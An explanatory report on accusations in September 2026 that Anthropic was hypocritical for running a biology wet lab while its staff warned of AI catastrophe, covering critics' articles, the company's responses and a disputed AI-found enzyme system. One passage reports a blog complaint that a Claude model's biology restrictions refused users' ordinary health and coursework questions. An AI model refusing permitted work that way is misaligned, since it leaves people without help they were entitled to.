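# Accusations of hypocrisy against Anthropic over its wet lab

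## What happened in September 2026?

In September 2026 Anthropic, a leading artificial intelligence (AI) developer, confirmed that it runs a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments on biological or chemical material. Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down. The company was also preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Writers at Breitbart, Legal Insurrection, RedState and other outlets contrasted these facts and accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, meaning that it professed a standard, or demanded it of others, without keeping it.

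### Anthropic and its life sciences team

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It has since presented itself as the careful one among the big AI developers, as Huamani noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and by September 2026 it had said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Without that reputation there would be little to accuse it of, since many companies run biology labs. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason, program computers and, as "agents", work through long tasks with little supervision.

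Eric Kauderer-Abrams heads Anthropic's life sciences team, which works on biology and medicine. In mid-2025 he left the diagnostics startup he ran to lead a group that barely existed, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), which reports a conversation he took part in at a biotechnology conference in May 2026. He said there that most of the team's effort goes into training Claude to match or beat human experts across biology. The team hopes to make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster. It also works directly on medicines. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports that by late October the team had six partners, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, and had begun its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

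### Why an AI company wants a wet lab

Biologists do much of their work on computers, and they call this work "in silico". A program can search a database of DNA sequences, predict a protein's shape or estimate whether a drug molecule will stick to its target. In a wet lab, people or robots handle the material itself by growing cells, purifying proteins, mixing reagents and measuring what happens. International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026) defines a wet lab by the same contrast between biological materials and computer simulation.

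A model's predictions about biology can contain errors that more computing won't reveal. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude agents, with only broad direction from the company's scientists, searched DNA data and picked out a set of enzymes with features resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene-editing medicines. The search involved no lab work, but nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, and finding out requires making them and observing how they work.

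Molecules that a model designs from scratch raise the same problem, because it takes an experiment to tell which ones work. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5.1 produced 12 candidate molecules meant to bind tightly to a protein, which is the usual first step towards disabling that protein with a drug. The hit rate was 50 percent, compared with the 10 to 15 percent usual for protein design projects, but half the candidates still failed.

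Experiments are also useful for training. Developers can train a model on mathematics or computer code by giving it problems whose answers a program can check, but biology offers few such problems. Kauderer-Abrams said in May that there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train against, only a consensus among experts, and that the team has had to find other ways to make training problems from biological data. A laboratory can produce results that go beyond what experts already agree on. Anthropic describes science as a loop in which a researcher runs an experiment, interprets it, revises the question and starts again, and it wants to tighten that loop. It said it built its own lab so that one team could both train Claude in biology and run the experiments.

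At the same conference, Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged the work's obvious hazard. The knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it can serve both medicine and weapons. A model that gets better at designing complicated therapeutic molecules also acquires knowledge that could help someone do harm. He said Anthropic needed to put as much work into safeguards as into capabilities, including filters that detect harmful intent in a user's request and rules on who gets access, which the company was still developing.

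### Biosafety levels

Work in wet labs varies widely in danger, from copying a gene into harmless bacteria to studying Ebola. A lab's biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4, describes the precautions it takes, with higher levels for more dangerous material.

Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Staff can work with them on an open bench. Level 2 is for microbes that cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard, such as salmonella. Level 2 labs restrict entry, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for any step that might release droplets into the air. Most ordinary molecular biology is done at these two levels.

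Precautions are much stricter at level 3, which is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal illness when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Ventilation draws air into the rooms so that it cannot drift out to the corridor, and staff pass through two sets of self-closing doors. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which kill many of the people they infect and for which there is often no vaccine or treatment. Staff work in a separate building or a sealed-off part of one, where they either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or use gloves to reach into sealed cabinets. Only a few dozen level 4 laboratories exist worldwide.

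### The warnings of 8 to 12 September

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

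Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan, as Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure of the race, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

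His former colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which is research into making AI systems do what their developers intend. Within a day he replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

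Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but it was not unusual. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports both numbers, along with a count of over 110 million views for Coxon's post. Some of those readers suspected calculated fear marketing ahead of the IPO. Hypocrisy was also being discussed. Stanciuc considered that explanation on 9 September, before the lab was in the news, and rejected it in favour of "a trap", in which everyone believes in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone.

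On 10 September, Anthropic reported cases in which people could have used its models to help develop biological weapons. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown, which he calls "pacing".

### The Reuters story of 18 September

Kauderer-Abrams spoke to Reuters on Tuesday 15 September, three days after the essay. That Friday, Reuters published Jeffrey Dastin and Michael Erman's article, *Exclusive-Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Geo News and Ya Libnan reprinted it under nearly the same headline.

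Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters anonymously that Anthropic had built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams then confirmed this on the record. He said that the final test in biology is still real lab work and that "we absolutely are doing that today". Like most biotech companies, he said, Anthropic does some experiments in its own facilities and some with outside partners. He explained that it was expanding its in-house share because it can do certain things much faster itself and wants first-hand experience of biology.

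The lab's purpose was unclear at first. The story was about Anthropic's drug ambitions, but after the interview a spokesperson clarified that the lab is not for drug discovery specifically, and declined to elaborate. The same day, Deutscher inferred that the lab would pursue other branches of biology as well. On 23 September Anthropic said the lab is for fundamental research, in which Claude looks for unfamiliar families of proteins in DNA data and generates hypotheses about them, and the team tests those hypotheses by experiment.

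The evidence about robots is weaker, because it comes from one of the two anonymous sources, who said that Anthropic wants to find out how far Claude can direct robotic equipment through experiments with limited human intervention. The spokesperson answered that the company considers human oversight and involvement essential for safety, and Kauderer-Abrams said automated lab work was in its "very early innings". Anthropic already had some of the tools. In August it had launched the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol that lets an AI model operate laboratory machines. Experiments often need several instruments to act in a fixed order, and researchers normally hand-write the scripts that coordinate them. Deutscher explains that Claude can use the protocol to write those scripts, and can also spot and fix errors in an experiment.

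Dastin and Erman described the lab as part of a larger push into medicine. At an event in San Francisco in June, Kauderer-Abrams had said that Anthropic would do preclinical work, the research that comes before trials in people, on diseases that drug companies find financially unattractive. Anthropic had also launched a product called Claude Science, brought the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis onto its board and bought a startup, Coefficient Bio, for a reported $400 million or so in stock. Kauderer-Abrams said that life sciences was already one of the company's biggest areas of investment, by headcount and resources, and the one where it thought powerful AI could do the most good. One of the anonymous sources said that Anthropic wants results against neglected diseases before its staff and the public stop believing that AI is worth the jobs, and possibly the lives, that may be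 lost because of it. This is one person's account of the company's reasoning, so it is limited evidence of Anthropic's motives.

In the text that Ya Libnan carried, the reporters also wrote that it was unclear which diseases Anthropic was working on and how much progress it had made, and that the company had not taken on human trials, which can last years. Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, had been working towards its first trial for years and had already postponed it. The two sources also said that pharmaceutical companies that buy Anthropic's AI services may worry that it will learn from their competing work.

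### How the lab became a controversy

Dastin and Erman contrasted the lab with the warnings before the conservative outlets did. In the second sentence of their story, they wrote that Anthropic was building the lab "at a time when fears of AI are gripping the public". Further down, in the text that Geo News carried, they listed events from the preceding two weeks: the researchers' extinction warnings, the report on biological weapons and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alongside these they mentioned the IPO, potentially worth $2 trillion, which was to raise more money for the same kind of AI development. Kauderer-Abrams replied that the life sciences team is "always balancing these things", making models better at developing medicines while taking care over how it deploys them.

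Timing contributed to the effect. Anthropic formed the research group behind the lab in the spring of 2026, and SynBioBeta mentioned the company's wet labs in May, so Anthropic had decided to build the lab months before Coxon resigned or Amodei's essay appeared. Readers who learned of all three within ten days could easily think Anthropic had started the lab after warning of danger.

The technology site TechCrunch also ran a story about the lab on 18 September, and the critical articles followed between 19 and 23 September. One of them, *Anthropic’s Wet Lab Raises Questions as AI Safety Warnings Mount* (Eastman, 2026), appeared on Legal Insurrection on 20 September. Eastman quoted the Reuters sentence about public fear in full and devoted the subheadline to the IPO.

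## What did the critics say?

Most critics made their case by contrasting Anthropic's warnings with its lab. Their headlines didn't name the principle the company had supposedly broken, and their articles pointed to several different ones.

### The articles of 18 to 24 September

News reporters were the first to contrast the prospect of cures with the talk of extinction. TechCrunch did so in its story of 18 September, much as Dastin and Erman had done for Reuters. Dastin and Erman wrote, both in their headline and in their opening sentence as reprinted by Ya Libnan, that Anthropic had "quietly" set up the lab. The word hints at concealment without alleging it, and critics soon used it in their own headlines.

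Lucas Nolan's article appeared on the right-wing news site Breitbart on 19 September. Nolan cited Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, on Anthropic's motives. He also wrongly defined a wet lab as a place for hazardous material, which would make the lab's mere existence alarming. Many wet labs handle only harmless microbes.

He also wrote that AI models conduct the experiments. Reuters, citing one anonymous source, had reported only an ambition to have Claude direct lab robots. Anthropic has since stated that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim*, 2026).

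Eastman, writing for the conservative law and politics blog Legal Insurrection on 20 September, got the definition right but was less reliable on the lab's purpose. She wrote that the experiments could expand research "especially in discovering treatment options for rare diseases", and linked to a Reuters story as her source. In that story, a spokesperson said that the lab was not for drug discovery specifically.

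Eastman, too, was skeptical of the warnings about AI. She opens by referring to "artificial intelligence hysteria being pushed by 'experts' and the mainstream media", so she can hardly argue that the lab is dangerous because the warnings are true. Her subheadline suggests a different complaint: "Meanwhile, Anthropic goes forward with plans for a massive IPO." She invites readers to connect the warnings with the share sale by writing "meanwhile", though she says only that both were happening.

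The sharpest headline came from Ben Smith at RedState, another conservative site, on 23 September. The headline of Smith (2026), *Anthropic Warns AI Could Kill Us All*, continued with "Then Quietly Builds a Wet Lab". In his summary line, Smith wrote that Anthropic had built the lab "while warning of AI catastrophe" and now wanted Claude involved in experiments. "While" is more accurate than "then", since SynBioBeta had mentioned the company's wet labs in May.

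Smith's headline also attributed individuals' statements to the company. The extinction warnings that month came from researchers posting on X, one of whom had just resigned. In his post, which Axios quoted, Coxon even complained that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private. Still, the headline had some basis. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had written "we" in his reply to Coxon, and Amodei had also given grim odds.

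A day later, Smith (2026) made a similar contrast in *Anthropic Warned AI Could Kill Us All*, pairing the warnings with the news that Claude had found a CRISPR-like enzyme system in 21 hours. That search took place entirely on computers, so Smith was now contrasting the warnings with Anthropic's use of AI in biology generally, which would hold even if the company had no wet lab.

### Other critics of the lab

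Suspicion of the lab appeared on liberal sites as well as conservative ones. On the Drudge Retort, a liberal discussion site, LampLighter (2026), in *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab as It Ramps AI Drug Program*, shared the Reuters story and asked what could go wrong with a bioengineering lab "under the control of AI". Nolan made the same mistake in his article a day later. Another commenter supposed that Anthropic needed revenue after its enormous spending on models, and worried that language models, which make things up even on simple subjects, could introduce errors into something as complicated as a living system. The thread also displayed a post by the market analyst George Pearkes, who was "looking forward to all sorts of people being very chill about this".

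These few remarks, most of them anonymous, are weak evidence of public opinion. But they show that readers of the Reuters story could come to worry about control and money without prompting from Breitbart or RedState.

The technology site Gagadget published the story in several languages, with different emphasis. In the headline of the Ukrainian version, *Anthropic відкрила «мокру» лабораторію* ("Anthropic opened a 'wet' laboratory"), Doroshenko asked why an AI giant needs real test tubes. The summary line mentioned secrecy and an interest in pathogens. The web address of the English version is much harsher, saying that Anthropic built "a secret biology lab" and "relaxed its own bioweapon safeguards". The German address includes the same two accusations. The accusation about safeguards is more serious than anything in Smith's headlines, because it alleges that Anthropic took a specific step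 that weakened protection against the danger it was warning about.

Bot Mutiny, a blog that covers AI failures and controversies, returned to the subject on 3 October with an unsigned article. Its headline described a lab that Anthropic "quietly ran" for months, and the writer said the public had learned of the lab only days before the company announced its first discovery there. The writer also noted that the company's account of the lab lists its safety conditions but describes no outside oversight. A critic could believe all of that account and still want someone other than Anthropic to check it.

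### Older complaints

The criticism behind Smith's headline, that Anthropic warns of something and then builds it, was familiar by September. Binoy Kampmark had made it from the left in April, in CounterPunch's *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026). He told readers to be wary of any company that "exerts moral muscle" while making harmful software and winning praise for curing the harm. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic created after warning of the dangers of frontier AI and refusing to help the Trump administration with mass surveillance.

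A *New Republic* column in May focused on money. The column-sharing site QOSHE gives its title as *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), and the summary said that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars". An Anthropic research agenda on the risks of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would build their own successors, prompted the column. Neither column was about the lab, which gave critics a new and more vivid example of an existing complaint.

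An earlier blog post criticized Anthropic from the opposite side. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, on the Cremieux blog by mid-June, argued that the company's alarm about biology could bring harsh regulation of existing biotechnology and slow the search for new treatments. It asked readers to imagine every future model with the biology restrictions that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had at release. Users could not ask about their own health problems or their undergraduate coursework, and a past interest in biology might be enough to have every question refused.

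This complaint predates the news about the lab, but it would support a stronger charge of hypocrisy than most of those that followed. Smith's headline contrasts a warning with an activity, whereas the Cremieux post describes a restriction on other people. If Anthropic limits what outsiders can do in biology while expanding its own biology work, a critic can argue that it demands a standard it doesn't keep. The critic would still have to show that the two kinds of work are alike, since a staffed laboratory with known projects may pose different risks from an anonymous chatbot user.

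### Who used the word "hypocrisy"?

Accusations of hypocrisy against AI companies predated the wet lab. On 10 September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, "critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". The column was about the big AI labs in general, and it reported the accusation without endorsing it. It also partly defended the companies, on the grounds that developers work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot see.

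Neither Eastman nor Smith used the word "hypocrisy" in a headline or summary line about the lab, and Eastman also left it out of her opening paragraphs. They implied the charge by juxtaposition, which is effective in a headline but leaves out the part of the accusation that can be checked. Hypocrisy requires breaking a standard, and "AI could kill us all" is a prediction, so a critic has to say what someone who believed it should have done differently.

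### Four separate claims

The critics' material supplies four answers to that question, and each depends on different facts.

| Claim | Who makes or suggests it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic hid the lab | Smith, Bot Mutiny and Gagadget's English version; Reuters hints at it with "quietly" | Anthropic kept the lab from the public when it ought to have disclosed it |
| The lab contradicts the call to slow down | Reuters, by listing the two together; Smith, by implication | The lab speeds up the kind of development that Amodei wants to slow |
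| The lab contradicts the warnings about biology | Gagadget's English version; Nolan suggests it by associating wet labs with hazardous material | The lab, or the AI training it supports, adds to the danger Anthropic warned about |
| The IPO shows what the warnings are for | Eastman, by implication; Nolan, through Eisman | The warnings serve the share sale, and that is why Anthropic makes them |

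Smith's headline is hard to place because it mixes two of these claims. Coxon and Hubinger were writing about superintelligence, but a reader who sees "could kill us all" next to "wet lab" will probably think of an escaped germ. A lab is relevant to the fear of superintelligence only if it helps make AI more capable, which is a question about the slowdown. The fear of engineered disease comes from Anthropic's report on biological weapons, and it raises separate questions about what the lab handles and what Claude learns from it.

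The claim about money also comes in two versions. Eastman's subheadline ties the warnings to the IPO. If there is a mechanism, it would be that frightening descriptions of AI make Anthropic's products look powerful and its shares valuable. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Selling AI Catastrophe. Its $8 Billion Loss Deserves More Attention*, later pointed to the company's operating loss and suggested that the regulation it favours could make competing with it more expensive. On this account, warnings that led to such regulation would benefit Anthropic even if it never sold shares to the public.

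A critic can't combine all four claims freely. Someone who thinks the warnings are a sales technique can coherently accuse Anthropic of insincerity, citing the lab as evidence that it doesn't believe them. But the same critic can't also cite the warnings as evidence that the lab is dangerous. The secrecy claim is independent of this choice, because a company can be open or secretive about a lab whether or not it is dangerous.

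## How did Anthropic and its defenders respond?

Anthropic made its first statements about the lab before the critical articles appeared. Kauderer-Abrams spoke to Reuters on 15 September, four days before Nolan's Breitbart article, the earliest from the three conservative sites. So when Kauderer-Abrams said that the life sciences team is "always balancing these things", he was responding to the tension between the lab and the warnings, not to Nolan, Eastman or Smith.

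Anthropic does not seem to have answered those three writers directly. Bot Mutiny, which gathered the company's statements from several news outlets on 3 October, quotes none that mention Breitbart, Legal Insurrection or RedState. Companies often ignore hostile commentary, so the silence is not evidence for or against the charge.

### The first statements

Kauderer-Abrams also told Reuters that Anthropic's mission is to develop powerful AI "in such a way that benefits the world". This answers Smith's headline better than the remark about balancing. Smith's contrast works only if a company that fears AI should leave it alone, which Anthropic has never claimed. Anthropic says it builds AI carefully and for good ends, and Kauderer-Abrams expects much of the good to come from biology.

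"Balancing" is harder to assess. The word implies that the work has risks as well as benefits, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when the risks would be too great. A critic could fairly ask which biology project Anthropic has turned down because of the danger, and Kauderer-Abrams named none in the remarks Reuters published.

Anthropic's other early statements seem meant to reassure a different audience, the drug makers that buy Claude. The company said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery and, as Deutscher reported, told Reuters that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Deutscher took the statement to Reuters as a hint that Anthropic might license Claude's discoveries to drug companies, because bringing a medicine to market costs billions of dollars and takes more than a decade.

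On 18 September, TechCrunch got its own confirmation that the lab existed, but Anthropic declined to give it details about the work. For the next five days, anyone writing about the lab had little information beyond its existence, its rough location and what it was not for.

### The announcement of 23 September

On Wednesday 23 September, the day Smith's first RedState article appeared, Anthropic introduced the lab in a blog post that also presented the lab's first result. A technical report with experimental data accompanied the post. A team could hardly have produced that report in the five days since the Reuters story, so the research was already under way when the story ran, though Anthropic may have chosen the date of the post with the publicity in mind.

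In the post, Anthropic places the lab in a long tradition, saying that several of the most useful tools in biology began when a scientist noticed something odd in a microbe. Bacteria use restriction enzymes to cut up the DNA of viruses, and researchers borrowed those enzymes to splice genes, which launched the biotechnology industry. A bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring supplied the heat-resistant enzyme for PCR, the DNA-copying method used in much of modern diagnostics. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as a strange repeated sequence. Anthropic formed its research group to see whether general AI models could make such discoveries systematic and faster.

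Readers now knew the lab's purpose, that the group had begun in spring 2026, and the names of six Anthropic scientists on the technical report, including Kauderer-Abrams. They also had a short account of the lab's biosafety conditions. News coverage became more matter-of-fact. The Society of Environmental Journalists item *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) quotes a report that calls it "a research lab the company opened this spring". Anthropic would not tell TechCrunch how many months the lab had been open.

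The company also corrected a mistake by Nolan and others about who does the experiments. Amodei, who did not mention Breitbart, wrote that Claude may one day run lab equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today".

### What Claude found

The discovery concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and particularly "jumbo" phages, whose genomes are unusually large. Some carry a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Biologists had already identified this enzyme, as Anthropic's post acknowledges. Claude drew attention to the DNA around the enzyme's gene. Next to that gene are a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long, according to the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The team named the whole arrangement array-associated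 reverse transcriptases, or ART.

The row of repeats resembles CRISPR. Bacteria that have CRISPR store scraps of DNA from past viruses between short repeats. They copy the scraps into RNA, and each piece of RNA guides a cutting protein to any virus with matching DNA. Researchers turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guides. If the RNAs from an ART array guide its enzyme in a similar way, biologists might be able to reprogram the enzyme too.

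*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system's arrays hold 3 to 21 copies of a repeat and that none has the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays. The team had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on the RNAs. Anthropic argues that the system is interesting because only a handful of known systems share this set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

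The search began with a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 worked from that brief for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

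ART came from a digression. One agent looked directly at the DNA letters next to an odd enzyme and reported noticing repeats "by eye". It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before filing its report.

Yoon and colleagues consider that detour the main point. Ordinary genome-search software sorts its results by features researchers specified in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to specify. Human experts notice oddities, but they cannot read through databases that double in size every four years.

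The wet lab played a small part in this first result. Scientists there found that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. Published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria also showed these RNAs, which made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That is a good reason to think the array matters to the virus, but it doesn't establish what the array does.

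### The dispute over credit

Biologists soon also criticized Anthropic over the announcement. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Carl Zimmer, reports the objections of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first found them in jumbo phages in 2022, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published.

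Scientists often find that others are working on the same thing. This case was more awkward because the Copenhagen team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude in the process. Mestre voiced concern that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Mestre said his team had already discovered this pattern, and he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. Bot Mutiny reviewed the coverage on 3 October and found no evidence that settled the question.

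Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It added that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first statement doesn't conflict with anything Mestre said, since the Copenhagen work was unpublished. The other two, if true, rule out both ways his conversations could have reached the lab. Outsiders can't check them, because only Anthropic can inspect its training data and access records. Mestre still decided to stop using Claude.

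The technical report contains some evidence against a leak. Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats in the DNA itself, and they trace this to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. A model that can generally notice repeats would not need to have learned about these from Copenhagen. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, and a model could have both this ability and prior knowledge of the repeats.

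Anthropic's documents differ on how much of the work Claude did alone. The blog post limits the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a second phase, after the search, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei was more careful than the post, writing that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The agents appear to have noticed the repeats without help, but people then decided how to follow them up.

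Other biologists thought Anthropic was claiming too much even if Claude had done everything itself. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Amodei acknowledged that a team at Stanford had earlier found a system "in some ways similar". *Media Monitor* describes a biologist's viral post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

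MIT Technology Review itself objected to how AI companies describe their products. It argued that scientists don't object to a better microscope, but the companies insist that their systems make the discoveries themselves. Some journalists accepted that description. In the Smithsonian magazine article *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) called the work a major advancement because the AI had done it mostly on its own, but noted that its usefulness, if any, was unclear.

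These biologists complained about credit and exaggeration. None of them accused Anthropic of doing dangerous work or of breaking its word about a slowdown. Their complaints still weaken Anthropic's position in the wider argument, because most of what the public knows about the lab comes from the same blog post, which was less exact about the scientists' role than the technical report published with it.

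### The case for the lab

The outside scientists whom Anthropic and reporters quoted discussed the enzyme, and hardly any addressed the lab. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing at MIT and the Broad Institute, comes closest to being an independent supporter. He reviewed the technical report, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it "merits further investigation". Anthropic chose these measured comments for its own announcement, and they don't address whether an AI company that warns of catastrophe should run a biology lab.

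Praise for Claude as a research tool is easier to find, but it comes from partners. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) appeared in February, months before the argument about the lab began. In it, Huynh of the Allen Institute, a nonprofit bioscience organisation, says its move to AI agents builds on tools its researchers already use, particularly Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. She wanted to apply AI to specific parts of research, such as data analysis, rather than everywhere. Anthropic's Jonah Cool said in the same article that the company aimed to work "with teams across the scientific process". He was describing a company that supplies other people's laboratories, and Anthropic has since started running its own as well.

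The arguments for the lab therefore come mainly from Anthropic. Kauderer-Abrams compares Anthropic with other biotech companies, which also split their experiments between their own facilities and outside partners. This answers the alarm in Nolan's article well, because wet labs are standard in that industry. But an ordinary biotech company does not also build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, or employ researchers who say that AI could kill everyone. Smith's contrast depends on that combination, which the comparison does not address.

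Anthropic also argues that computer predictions need physical tests. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets. Wet lab tests found working designs for 14 of them. Claude can speed up the design work, but the testing still takes weeks.

However, two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and ran those tests, rather than Anthropic's own lab. They did so again for Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), published on 20 October, a month after the company's lab became public knowledge. That time, an internal research model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups that Anthropic had developed with Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and the two testing firms checked 211 designs. Using outside firms helps credibility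 because Anthropic does not evaluate its own designs.

The need for experiments explains why Anthropic wants access to a wet lab, but not why it had to own one. Anthropic defends owning the lab by citing speed and the benefits of having a single team. An outside firm can test a finished list of designs, but it is less suited to open-ended work like the ART project, in which each result changes what the scientists want to try next. This argument is reasonable, but the same team is also responsible for training Claude in biology, so a critic worried about the pace of AI could accept Anthropic's claims about efficiency and count them against the lab.

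The biologists who mocked the announcement may have made a better case for the lab than its defenders did. If finding a strange cluster of genes is the easy part and working out its function is the real discovery, then the next step for ART is experimental. The viral post was about credit, and its author may not care where that work happens, but the same reasoning supports having wet labs.

Amodei made the medical case for using AI in biology long before the lab existed. Anthropic's September post links to the biology section of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The essay imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them by controlling lab robots or telling people what to do, so its readers had little reason to be surprised by a wet lab in 2026. On this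 account, cures are a large part of the reason to build powerful AI, and a company that stayed out of biology would be accepting the technology's risks while giving up its best use.

The lab's connection to medicine is still indirect, however, because its first result is an enzyme system with no known function. Such discoveries can lead to treatments, as restriction enzymes and CRISPR did, but people remember those examples because they succeeded, and most odd sequences in a phage genome will never lead to a drug.

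## Was the lab a secret?

Some critics wrote that Anthropic had built its lab "quietly" and others called the lab "secret", which are different accusations. A company keeps a lab secret by trying to stop outsiders from finding out about it, such as by denying that it exists or disguising what the company is hiring for. If a company just doesn't issue a press release, the lab is unannounced, but people in the field may still know about it. Anthropic did not announce its lab until September 2026, but a specialist publication had written about it in May.

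A lab in Reedley, a California town near Fresno, could accurately be called secret. City officials did not know about it until December 2022, when a city inspector noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, an unlicensed company was keeping vials labelled as infectious agents and about a thousand laboratory mice.

### Public mentions before September

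Anthropic had talked openly about its plans in biology for most of a year before the lab became news. Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) in November 2025 that the company eventually wanted Claude to run experiments on its own. The product he was promoting connected Claude to services biologists already use, such as the PubMed index of research papers, so readers would have pictured those experiments in customers' laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research. Scientists there would use Claude "to plan and execute experiments", again in laboratories Anthropic did not own.

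In April, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old startup with fewer than ten people. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* put the price at roughly 0.1 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation at the time and reported that the staff would join Kauderer-Abrams's group. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase to Reuters but would not discuss the price. According to SynBioBeta, the company wanted people who knew how to run a biotech programme, from choosing targets and drug types to planning a portfolio. Such a programme needs experiments, but a company can pay outside firms to do them, so the purchase did not show that Anthropic had its own wet lab.

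Biosecurity specialists noticed the purchase. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists it in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) with the Allen Institute and HHMI partnerships as Anthropic's bets on biology. The list does not include a lab. At about the time Anthropic was setting up its own lab, some of the experts NTI consulted noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools. NTI thought the pause might reflect a more cautious policy at Anthropic and OpenAI.

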